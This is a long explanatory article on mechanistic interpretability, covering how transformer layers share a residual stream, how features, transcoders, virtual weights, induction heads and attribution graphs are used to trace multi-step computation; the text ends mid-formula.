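# How features compose across the layers of a transformer into multi-step, program-like computation

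## What is a feature, and what do the layers of a transformer share?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes in text and gives a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. To do this, it passes the text through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). Training, not a programmer, produces the rules these layers apply, and encodes them in billions of numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover the rules from those numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a program's binary file back into source code that a person can read.

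Some predictions seem to require more than one step. To finish "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model could go from the city to the state (Texas) and then from the state to its capital (Austin), or it could have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. If it takes the two steps, an early layer has to compute "Texas" and add the result to the residual stream, a vector that later layers can read. The leading hypothesis is that "Texas" is represented as a direction in that vector's space.

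### One token's path through the layers

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table turns each token, such as "Dallas", into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vector then goes through the layers in order. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

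Attention moves information between positions in the text. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. In a decoder-only model, the design of GPT-3 and most language models since, a head at each position scores that position and all the earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted average of what it reads there. It then adds the result to the vector at its own position. Because a head can't read from later positions, the position of the final "is" can receive information from "Dallas", but not the reverse. Elhage and colleagues point out that one pair of matrices determines which positions a head reads from, and a separate pair determines what it copies from them.

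The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a longer list, typically four times as long, and puts each entry through a nonlinear function that roughly cuts off negative values. A second matrix brings the list back to the vector's original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron.

After the last layer comes the unembedding, a matrix that converts the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Leaving aside a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each part reads it, the whole of one layer fits in two lines, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), write in much this form:

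x_mid = x_in + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_out = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Each part adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so at any depth the vector at a position equals the original embedding plus everything that the attention heads and MLPs have added there so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer writes its negative, and they saw hints that some neurons and heads do this, clearing space for others. Because the stream is a plain sum, one can also calculate an implied connection, or "virtual weight", between two distant layers by multiplying their weights together.

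The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it and reading from it. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 MLPs have already written to the stream, each with four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. That makes a hundred neurons in earlier layers for every dimension, and about a hundred more in later layers that read from the stream.

Real models vary this design but keep the principle of adding to a shared state. Pythia, a family of open research models, runs attention and the MLP in parallel instead of in sequence. Many recent models split the MLP into "experts" and send each token to only a few of them. According to *R-lens*, a 2026 post on reading the middle layers of models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash carries a matrix between its parts where older models carry a single vector.

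### Features, neurons and superposition

Researchers look for a feature such as "Texas" in a direction in the residual stream rather than in a single number, because the stream's individual coordinates have no special status. Every layer reads the stream through a matrix, so one could rotate the whole space, rotate the matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically with different numbers in each coordinate.

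As a working definition, a feature is a direction or unit in the model's activations that represents a recognisable property of the input or of the coming output, such as "this text is in French" or "the next word names a state". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found it hard to give a satisfactory definition and weighed three candidates. The one they had in mind while writing defines a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would give its own neuron.

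If features are directions, a hidden state h is a weighted sum of them, as *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) sets out:

h = α₁f₁ + α₂f₂ + α₃f₃ + … + b

Each f is a feature's direction, each α measures how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant offset. The best-known example is from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". This idea, the linear representation hypothesis, concerns only how a model stores a property, and the model may still need highly nonlinear computation to work out whether the property holds.

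The hypothesis has some experimental support. Simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts in activations, and adding a single direction to the stream can change a model's behaviour in the expected way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, takes such results as support for a weak version and treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Some concepts may need more than one direction. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a study of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, considers it quite plausible that some features are curved surfaces of several dimensions.

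Inside the MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, so the coordinates there, called neurons, do have special status, and it makes sense to ask what a single neuron responds to. Sometimes a neuron responds to one clear thing, but often it is "polysemantic", which means that it responds to several unrelated things.

The usual explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions or neurons. Elhage and colleagues (2022) showed that this can happen in tiny networks trained to compress a list of made-up features x into a shorter vector, h = Wx, and then recover the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. One network had five features and two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, it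 began to store the others too, at other angles, which a version without the ReLU never did.

A small example shows why superposition works and when it fails. Suppose five feature directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, the signal is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along its two neighbours and −0.81 along the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from each and setting negatives to zero leaves only the right feature, at 0.69. If two features that are not neighbours are active, each reduces the other's signal to 0.19, so the subtraction removes both and leaves only the feature between them, which was not active. Superposition therefore works only if features seldom occur together, which is plausible for language, since most sentences have nothing to do with Texas, for example. The interference is also much milder in thousands of dimensions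 than on a circle, because a vast number of directions can be almost at right angles to each other.

These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and the 2022 paper says it is unclear which results carry over to real networks. A polysemantic neuron also does not prove superposition, because features can be orthogonal to one another without being aligned with the neurons. Every neuron then responds to several features, even though no feature interferes with another.

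### Three ways to learn the features

If neurons mix concepts, researchers can train a second network whose units each represent a single concept. The three main kinds of network used for this differ in their inputs and in what they are trained to reproduce.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) encodes a model's activations at one place as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to reconstruct the activations from that list. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write the two stages as f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec, where x is the activation, x̂ is its reconstruction, and σ is a function that zeroes small values. Each entry of f is one learned feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the number of active entries. The SAEs they released for Google's open Gemma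 3 models have between about 16,000 and a million features, and training aims for about 10 to 150 to be active on a given token. They call the learned units "latents" to distinguish them from the features the model is thought to contain. Most of the literature calls both "features", which makes it easy to forget that latents are only estimates of the model's features.

A transcoder takes an MLP's input and approximates its output. An SAE can identify the features present before and after an MLP, but it doesn't show how the MLP computes one set from the other. Dunefsky and colleagues attribute this to the fact that an SAE feature is typically a mixture of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder can replace the MLP when tracing a computation. Each of its features has a read vector, which determines how strongly the feature responds to the stream, and a write vector,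 which it adds to the stream when active. Transcoder features seem no harder to understand than SAE features. In a blind comparison on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the team found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder features and 38 of 50 random SAE features.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reads the residual stream at every layer and is trained to reproduce the outputs of all the MLPs together. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) let each feature read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so the reconstruction of the fifth layer's MLP can use features from layers one to five. Several MLPs in a row may strengthen the same feature. A CLT can represent that feature once instead of repeating it at every layer, as a set of single-layer transcoders would, and this shortens the chains of features. But CLTs are large,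 because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs and ordinary transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but CLTs only for the two smallest, of 270 million and 1 billion.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, so not everyone accepts that a second network is necessary.

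### Changing an activation to see what it does

A direction that is active on text about Texas may not contribute to the model's answer "Austin". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats such correlations as clues and calls an explanation "mechanistic" only if it holds up under intervention on the model.

The bluntest intervention is ablation, in which the experimenter switches a unit off, or removes the stream's component along a chosen direction, and checks what gets worse. Switching a unit off can mean setting it to zero or to its average value over many texts. The average is often the fairer choice, since a unit may rarely be at zero in normal use.

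Patching replaces an activation from one input with the corresponding activation from another. For example, one could run the model on the Dallas sentence and on the same sentence about Chicago, then copy a single activation from the second run into the first. If the answer moved from Austin towards Springfield, that activation would carry information that distinguishes the two sentences. Steering, which needs no second input, adds a multiple of a chosen feature direction v to the stream, giving h + αv. This makes the feature stronger than the text alone would.

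### Reading a middle layer in words

All of this requires knowing which direction to look at. Tools called lenses offer a shortcut by translating the residual stream at a middle layer into a ranked list of tokens.

The oldest is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the unembedding directly to the middle layer, which, as *U-Space* (2026) notes, treats all the remaining layers as if they did nothing. This approximation is fair near the top of the stack but poor lower down. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) trained a small correction for each layer and got more reliable predictions. But they trained each correction to match the model's final output, which is a drawback for studying intermediate steps, because the lens may show "Austin" at a layer where the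 stream so far holds only "Texas".

In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic published a lens that avoids much of this. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Imagine nudging the residual stream very slightly at one layer and one position, and recording how the final-layer vectors move, both at that position and at every later one. For tiny nudges the response is proportional to the nudge, so a matrix (the Jacobian) captures it completely. On a single text this matrix mixes what a direction generally does with what it happens to be doing there. The team therefore averages over positions and a thousand texts, which gives one matrix J for each layer, and reads an activation h as

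softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

where W_U is the unembedding and norm the model's usual final rescaling. Set J to the identity matrix and the logit lens comes back. The procedure also gives each token in the vocabulary a direction of its own at every layer, which one can then ablate or steer.

These directions affect what the model says. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the readout just before the answer, and when they swapped the soccer component of the stream for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps brought the new item into the model's top five outputs 88% of the time. The lens captures only a small part of the stream, but that part matters most for what the model can say. The team split each of its own vectors for various concepts into a part the lens can express and a remainder.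 The first part held only 6–7% of the variance, yet swapping it worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the averaging weights each direction by the product of three quantities: how large its effect is, how steady the effect stays over later positions, and how similar it is from one context to the next. The topic of a document scores high on steadiness, while the grammatical type of a word scores low. A direction with a strong effect that differs from context to context can drop out of the average.

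The J-lens is also limited to concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. This noise is partly a fault of the method. *R-lens* describes a version that holds certain nonlinear factors constant while computing the Jacobian, so that fewer errors build up through the layers. On the word "Jordan" in a sentence about the athlete Michael Jordan, this version shows "basketball" at layer 4, while the J-lens doesn't show it until layer 20. However, it didn't help on the smallest models tested. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, further sort activations into clusters, fit a Jacobian to each, and mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. In their preliminary tests, this "J++ lens" did better than both earlier versions.

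The J-lens may not be worth using on small models. *J-lens*, a LessWrong post on a failed replication with GPT-2, found that it did worse than the logit lens at almost every layer. The lens was fitted on 30 texts, and later 150, instead of a thousand, and GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

Any lens shows what the residual stream contains, but not how the model computes it. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, distinguishes finding a model's variables from finding its algorithm, and classes the J-lens as a tool for finding variables. The J-lens could reveal "Texas" halfway through the layers, but identifying which heads and neurons wrote it there, and which ones use it next, requires examining the weights.

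## How does a later layer read what an earlier layer wrote?

Suppose a neuron in layer 5 becomes active when the text is about Texas, and a neuron in layer 20 raises the probability of "Austin". The two are connected only through the residual stream. The layer-5 neuron adds a vector to the stream, and the layer-20 neuron measures how far the stream points in a certain direction. The strength of their connection depends on how well the added vector lines up with that direction.

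### The virtual weight between two units

Call the earlier unit s and the later one t. When s has activation a, it adds a times its write vector d to the stream. Unit t takes the dot product of the stream with its read vector e, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Because the stream is a sum, the dot product splits into a sum as well:

input to t = a × (d · e) + (everything else in the stream) · e

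The number d · e is the virtual weight from s to t. Training fixes it, so it is the same for every text, while a changes from token to token. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) bases a method for interpreting transcoder features on this split between input-dependent and fixed parts. The formula doesn't depend on the number of layers between s and t. Normalisation rescales the stream before each reading, but by the same factor for all contributions at a position.

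In a four-dimensional example, the Texas unit writes (1, 1, 0, 0) and the Austin unit reads along (1, 1, 0, 1), where the fourth coordinate encodes that the question asks for a capital. The virtual weight between them is the dot product of these vectors, 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2. When the Texas unit has an activation of 3, it adds 6 to the Austin unit's input, as intended.

Another unit responds to French text and reads along (0, 1, 2, 0). Texas has nothing to do with French, but the virtual weight between the two units is 1, so the Texas unit adds 3 to the French unit's input. If the French unit needs an input above 4 to become active, this accidental connection has no effect. But if the Texas unit's activation rose to 5, the French unit would become active on an English sentence.

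Giving unrelated units perpendicular directions would prevent such accidents, but four dimensions only have room for four perpendicular directions. A large model also has far more units than dimensions, so almost every pair of units has some virtual weight, whether or not it serves a purpose. Anyone reading a model's circuits from its weights has to separate the useful connections from the accidental ones.

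### What a head matches and what it copies

The formula above applies to two units at the same position in the text. Information has to pass through an attention head to get from "Dallas" to the final "is".

A head has four matrices. W_Q and W_K turn the stream at each position into a query and a key, and the dot product of position i's query with position j's key gives the score for reading from j at i. W_V extracts a value from each position, and W_O writes the weighted average of these values into the stream. The matrices only ever act in pairs, so Elhage and colleagues merge each pair into one:

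score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

output at i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, where W_OV = W_O W_V

Here x_i is the stream at position i, and A_ij is the attention weight that the softmax function computes from the scores. W_QK defines the head's query-key (QK) circuit, which determines where the head reads. W_OV defines its output-value (OV) circuit, which determines what it copies from there.

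If we hold a head's attention weights fixed at the values recorded on a text, the rest of the head is linear. A unit that writes direction d at position j with activation a then adds a × A_ij × (e · W_OV d) to the input of a unit that reads along direction e at position i. Here e · W_OV d is a virtual weight with the matrix W_OV between the two directions, and A_ij is the attention weight, which depends on the text.

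### Expanding a model into paths

Elhage and colleagues used this linearity to rewrite small transformers without MLPs as sums of separate paths from an input token to an output score. A model with no layers just multiplies the embedding by the unembedding, W_U W_E, so it can only learn which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Every larger transformer still contains this direct path. One attention layer adds a path for each head:

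scores = W_U W_E + Σ_h A_h (W_U W_OV,h W_E)

A_h moves information between positions, and the bracket acts on the token at each position. Multiplied out, the bracket is a table showing how much attending to each token raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries. In the one-layer model studied, most heads mainly copied, meaning that attending to a token raised the probability of that same token coming next.

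The tables also explain some odd mistakes. What a head adds to the output depends on the token it attends to, not on the current token. A head that uses an earlier "keep" to predict both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

With two layers, the product of the layers expands like ordinary brackets. If H₁ and H₂ stand for the combined effect of the heads in each layer, with the attention weights held fixed,

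(1 + H₂)(1 + H₁) = 1 + H₁ + H₂ + H₂H₁

The last term contains the paths that run through one head in each layer. With twelve heads per layer, there are 144 of these, plus 24 paths through a single head and the direct path. The expansion can't be carried through an MLP, because the MLP's nonlinear function doesn't distribute over a sum. This is a serious limit, since MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

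### Three ways for one head to use another's output

An earlier head's output can enter a later head through its value, its query or its key.

In value-composition (V-composition), the later head copies the earlier head's output to another position. The pair behaves like an additional head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head, with attention pattern A₂A₁ and output-value matrix W_OV,2 W_OV,1. For example, if each head copies from the previous token, the pair copies from two tokens back.

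Query-composition (Q-composition) and key-composition (K-composition) change where the later head reads. In Q-composition, the later head builds its query from what an early head wrote. For example, if an early head has copied "Texas" to the final position, a later head can use it in its query there to match earlier mentions of the state. In K-composition, the early head's output changes the keys at positions the later head might read from. Neither case reduces to a single head with a fixed attention pattern.

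To find out which heads compose, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the heads' matrices together and compared the size of the product with the sizes of the separate matrices, subtracting the value expected for random matrices. In a two-layer model, they reported substantial K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads, and no substantial Q- or V-composition. They later corrected their diagram of these scores because of a software bug. In a separate test, removing all the virtual attention heads while holding the attention patterns fixed hardly changed the model's loss (its average prediction error), which supports the finding that V-composition was not substantial. Elhage and colleagues speculate that virtual heads matter more in larger models.

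### The induction head, step by step

The K-composition in that model produces what Elhage and colleagues call induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before. For example, after "A B … A", they predict "B".

1. In the first layer, a head at the position of B attends to the token before it. It writes into the stream there that the preceding token was A.
2. In the second layer, at the final A, the induction head computes a query from the current token, A.
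3. The same head computes a key at each earlier position from what the first-layer head wrote there. The key at B's position therefore represents A. It matches the query, so most of the attention goes to that position.
4. The head copies the token at that position, B, to the final position, and the unembedding turns it into a higher score for B.

The key describes the token one place back, so when the query matches A, the induction head attends to B. A single attention layer can't do this, because when it computes its keys, the stream at B's position contains only B's embedding and position. The induction head needs the first head's output, so the two must run in sequence. If A hasn't occurred before, the induction head attends to the first token in the text and adds almost nothing.

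Elhage and colleagues tested the explanation on random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help on such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. They also checked the weights. If the explanation is correct, the QK circuit, traced back through the first-layer head, should match each token with itself, and the OV circuit should raise the logit of the token it copies. They measured both with eigenvalues, where a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens reinforces itself. All the induction heads scored near the maximum on both measures. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that positive eigenvalues don't strictly prove copying, but combined with the random-token test they are strong evidence. Large models also contain many induction heads, built from the same K-composition with a previous-token head.

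### Neurons that multiply two readings

A traditional MLP neuron takes one reading of the stream and applies a nonlinear function to it. The neurons in Llama, OLMo, Gemma and many other recent models take two readings and multiply them. As Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write it, each such neuron adds to the stream

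Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out

The neuron has two read vectors, w_gate and w_in, and one write vector, w_out. Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is close to z when z is large and close to zero when z is very negative, with a shallow dip to about −0.28 in between. (Gemma uses a similar function.) A few values show what the product does:

| Gate reading | Linear reading | Multiple of w_out written |
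|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| −4 | 3 | −0.2 |
| 4 | −3 | −11.8 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.8 |

In the top three rows, the neuron computes a conjunction, writing a large positive amount only if both properties are present. Such a neuron could write "Austin" when the state is Texas and the question asks for a capital. In an example from Gerstner and Schütze, the gate detects that the next word should be a verb, while w_in and w_out both point along the direction for "review". The neuron strengthens an existing prediction of "review", but only where a verb fits.

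The bottom two rows show why the comparison with a logical AND is imperfect. With a positive gate and a negative linear reading, the neuron subtracts its write vector. With both readings negative, it adds a little. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) found a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B for which the last case matters. It writes the direction for "again", and both its read vectors point roughly in the opposite direction. The gate was positive and the linear reading negative 67.7% of the time, often before adverbs such as "meanwhile" and "instead", although they had expected the readings usually to have the same sign because the read vectors are so similar. Both readings were negative only about 17% of the time, but in the strongest of these cases "again" was a likely next word, such as after "once". A search for only the neuron's largest positive activations would have missed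 these cases.

In many other neurons, Gerstner and Schütze found what they call double checking, where the two read vectors are nearly perpendicular but seem to represent the same concept. This may protect against accidental overlaps, since an unrelated write vector would have to line up with both read vectors to activate the neuron.

### Erasing what an earlier layer wrote

A neuron can erase a component of the stream by reading along a direction v and writing along −v. If the stream contains 3v and the neuron writes −3v, later units that read along v get zero.

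Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in neurons whose read and write vectors point in nearly opposite directions, and in heads that attend mainly to their own position and write the negative of much of what they read there. They note that such weights might delete information only in certain contexts, instead of freeing space in general. A gated neuron is well suited to such selective deletion. If the "review" neuron wrote the opposite direction, it would weaken "review" where a verb fits and leave it unchanged elsewhere.

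Erasure complicates the use of virtual weights. The Texas unit may have a large virtual weight to the Austin unit, while a neuron in between reads the Texas direction and cancels it. The Austin unit then receives the sum of the direct input and an indirect input of the opposite sign.

### Large weights that do nothing useful

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study these accidental connections, called interference weights, and consider them a central issue in describing a whole model by its weights. The Anthropic team used attribution graphs, which trace the features active on one prompt, mainly to avoid interference weights.

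*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that interference weights exist in a trained language model. The model has one layer, with four attention heads, an MLP of 1,024 neurons and a stream of 256 dimensions. It has no normalisation, so the virtual weights are exact products of its matrices. Turner, Wu and Batson replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and wrote out every connection among tokens, positions, features and output scores. The model's 2.9 million parameters became about 331 million virtual weights.

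They measured two properties of a virtual weight. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities:

effectiveness = ½ × average over texts of Var_p(a)

Here *a* lists how much the weight adds to each possible next token's score, and the variance counts each token in proportion to its probability *p*. A weight that raises all the scores equally has no effectiveness, because the probabilities stay the same. A weight that raises only very improbable tokens has little effectiveness. The formula approximates the KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the model's outputs with and without the weight. A weight's helpfulness is how much removing it increases the model's loss on average. If removing the weight lowers the loss, the weight is harmful.

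One of their examples is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict the final "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to an output token goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. It does little damage because other paths push the score for "utions" down. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the best weights from "IN". When the team sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped down the list and "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

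The largest weights are only sometimes misleading. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights went to the bytes that begin Chinese characters and were helpful. For a feature that responds to new lines in code, the largest positive weights came from positions in the text, but the feature barely depended on position. The position signal that arrived through attention almost exactly cancelled the direct one, leaving roughly a constant. The useful weights were negative ones from whitespace tokens other than the newline, which kept the feature from responding to those tokens in code.

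Across the whole model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and the most effective helpful weight of each kind was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed among the moderately effective ones. Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of prediction error), and removing 85% raised it by 0.07, against a final training loss of about 3.33.

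This removes useless connections well, but it leaves too many for anyone to read the circuit. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights had positive average helpfulness. Preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would take an estimated 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million, for a model with 2.9 million parameters. Turner and colleagues conclude that better filtering won't solve this and that the model needs to be described in different units. They also note that their measures take too much computation to apply in full to large models, so it remains unknown how much of the connectivity in a frontier model is interference, though frontier models certainly have far more units than dimensions, which is what causes it.

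### Counting only connections that get used

A cheaper correction uses the fact that many accidental connections join features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues proposed target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), which multiplies a virtual weight V by a factor calculated from a large set of texts:

TWERA from s to t = V × (average of a_s × a_t) / (average of a_t)

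The factor is the average activation of s, counting each token in proportion to how active t is on it. If the Texas and French features are never active on the same token, the factor is zero, which removes the accidental weight from the four-dimensional example.

In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner tested whether connections ranked in this way help predict what a feature does. Their example has two features that both respond to "green" and directly promote words for green. When asked for the colour of grass, the model answers "Green". Suppressing the first feature changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second has no effect. The difference is visible in their TWERA connections, where the first feature feeds features for colour names, including one that promotes the word "green", and the second mainly feeds features for hexadecimal colour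 codes. When the team asked for the hex value of green and suppressed the second feature, the answer changed from the code for green to the code for blue.

They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the model's answer on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely each was to be that one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.457 when given only the texts that most activated each feature. Adding the output tokens that each feature promotes directly gave 0.446, while adding the downstream features instead gave 0.381. All three together gave 0.355. The downstream features help, but even the best score is closer to chance than to perfect. The test used only ten groups, and the team presents the result as preliminary.

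TWERA also has drawbacks. Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that its values often differ greatly from the underlying weights, which makes the result depend on the texts used to calculate it. A connection with a tiny virtual weight can rank above one with a large virtual weight if its features are active together much more often. TWERA also misses successful suppression. If s always keeps t from becoming active, the two are never active together, so TWERA gives their connection a value of zero.

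Their alternative, WeightLens, needs no such set of texts. It keeps only the virtual weights that are far larger than the rest, uses them to guess which tokens activate a feature, and runs each token through the model to check. On features that respond to particular tokens, its descriptions matched or beat those of methods that rely on large datasets. It can't describe features that depend on context. The check covers the tokens that activate a feature but not those it promotes, so it couldn't catch a misleading output connection like the one from "IN" to "utions".

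### Fixed wiring and Loom attention

Even if every virtual weight were intended, fixed connections would still be a problem when different tokens need different circuits. *Rewirable Circuits in Transformers with Loom Attention* (Xiao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for attention heads, calling a head's output a writer and its query, key and value inputs readers. Attention determines which tokens a head reads from, but the virtual weights determine which earlier heads it reads from, and these weights are the same for every token.

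A head can effectively switch itself off by attending to a token that carries almost no information, often the first one in the text. Xiao and colleagues prove that, at any one token, this is all the control a standard transformer has over its direct connections between heads. The strength of the connection from writer i to reader j is the fixed virtual weight multiplied by

c_ij = g_i × g′_j

where g_i is zero if the writer is off and g′_j is zero if the reader is off. Suppose a token needs writer 1 connected to reader 1 and writer 3 connected to reader 3. All four have to be on. If writer 1 also has a virtual weight to reader 3, that connection is then open as well, and so is the one from writer 3 to reader 1 if it has a weight. The two circuits interfere. Training could avoid this by giving the circuits separate parts of the stream, but then no token could ever connect writer 1 to reader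 3 directly.

A model can get around the restriction with spare heads that have different fixed inputs, switching on whichever one is required. But full flexibility at realistic sizes takes a number of heads per reader that grows in proportion to the number of earlier writers. The proof covers direct connections between heads. An MLP between two heads could still pass on the first head's output conditionally, as a gated neuron does, but this requires extra neurons and a step of depth.

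Loom attention makes the connections between heads depend on the token. Each token gets a second store besides the residual stream, a matrix with a limited number of slots. When a head (the writer) writes its output o, it also computes a key k that determines which slots the output goes into. A later head (the reader) computes a query q for each of its inputs and receives (q · k) × o from that writer. The product q · k acts as a virtual weight that the model recomputes at each token. With suitable keys and queries, writer 1 can reach reader 1 without reaching reader 3. Interference returns only when there are more active writers than slots.

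Xiao and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model of this kind on the same 300 billion tokens as the standard Pythia models. Its average score on ten benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt, was 59.9%. This matched the 12-billion-parameter Pythia and exceeded the 56.3% scored by the Pythia of its own size. It used about 2% more computation per token than the smaller Pythia but ran 10–15% slower. In the upper half of the layers, 74% of its heads were active at a typical token, compared with 23% in Pythia. This fits the idea that many heads in standard models are inactive because they serve circuits that the current token doesn't need.

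Rewiring accounts for only part of the gain. At a smaller size, a version trained with fixed keys and queries, so that its connections didn't depend on the token, kept 56% of the improvement over a standard transformer. That share must come from the second store itself. Fixing only the queries hurt performance more than fixing only the keys, so it seems more important for the token to affect where a layer reads than where it writes.

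Loom attention makes circuits harder to trace, because the connection through the second store exists only for a particular token and researchers must run the model to find it. In a standard transformer, they can calculate the direct connection between two heads once and use it for every text.

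## How is a chain of features traced on a single prompt?

A large model has too many virtual weights for anyone to read, but only about a hundred learned features are active at each position of a given prompt. An attribution graph leaves out the inactive features. For the Dallas prompt, its nodes would be the input tokens, the active features and the most likely next tokens, and its edges would show how much each node adds to each later node. Most current tools follow the method of Ameisen and colleagues, who extended work by Dunefsky and colleagues.

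### Replacing the MLPs

The first step is to replace every MLP with a transcoder, so that the computation runs through a few active features. The result, called the replacement model, is a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that Ameisen and colleagues trained matched the original model's most likely next token on only 50% of test prompts. They had left out the easiest prompts, but the gap is still large because errors in one layer feed into the next.

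To study a single prompt, they add the errors back in. They run the original model, record what each MLP wrote at each position, and calculate what the transcoder missed. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, who apply the method to prompts containing images, write this as

e(x) = MLP(x) − TC(x)

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output. With e(x) added as a constant, the "local replacement model" reproduces the original's output exactly on this prompt. That would be true even of a terrible transcoder, which would just have large error terms, so the match isn't evidence that the features are right.

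Each error term becomes a node in the graph. It has edges to later nodes but none leading into it, so any path traced back to an error node stops there. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled capitalization and spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the team couldn't trace the refusal back to the text.

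Errors tend to be largest in the middle layers. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. With ten active features allowed per layer, the CLT left about 5–12% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained in the first few layers, but more than 40% in layers 15 to 19. They then allowed the same total of 360 active features to be distributed freely across layers. Many shifted from the last layers to the middle, which reduced the error in layers 15 to 19 by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Graphs built from this CLT were more complete, though an average of 27% of the variance remained unexplained.

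### Freezing attention and normalisation

The attention softmax and normalisation are the two nonlinear operations that remain between features. Ameisen and colleagues hold both at the values recorded on the prompt, so the only nonlinearity left is each feature's activation threshold.

Freezing these values makes the effect of one feature on another's input an exact number. Otherwise, the effect would depend on the size of the change considered. But the resulting graph can't show how a feature changes where a head attends, and because the frozen values come from one prompt, even a small rewording needs a new graph.

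### Computing the edges

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s × (d_s · J e_t)

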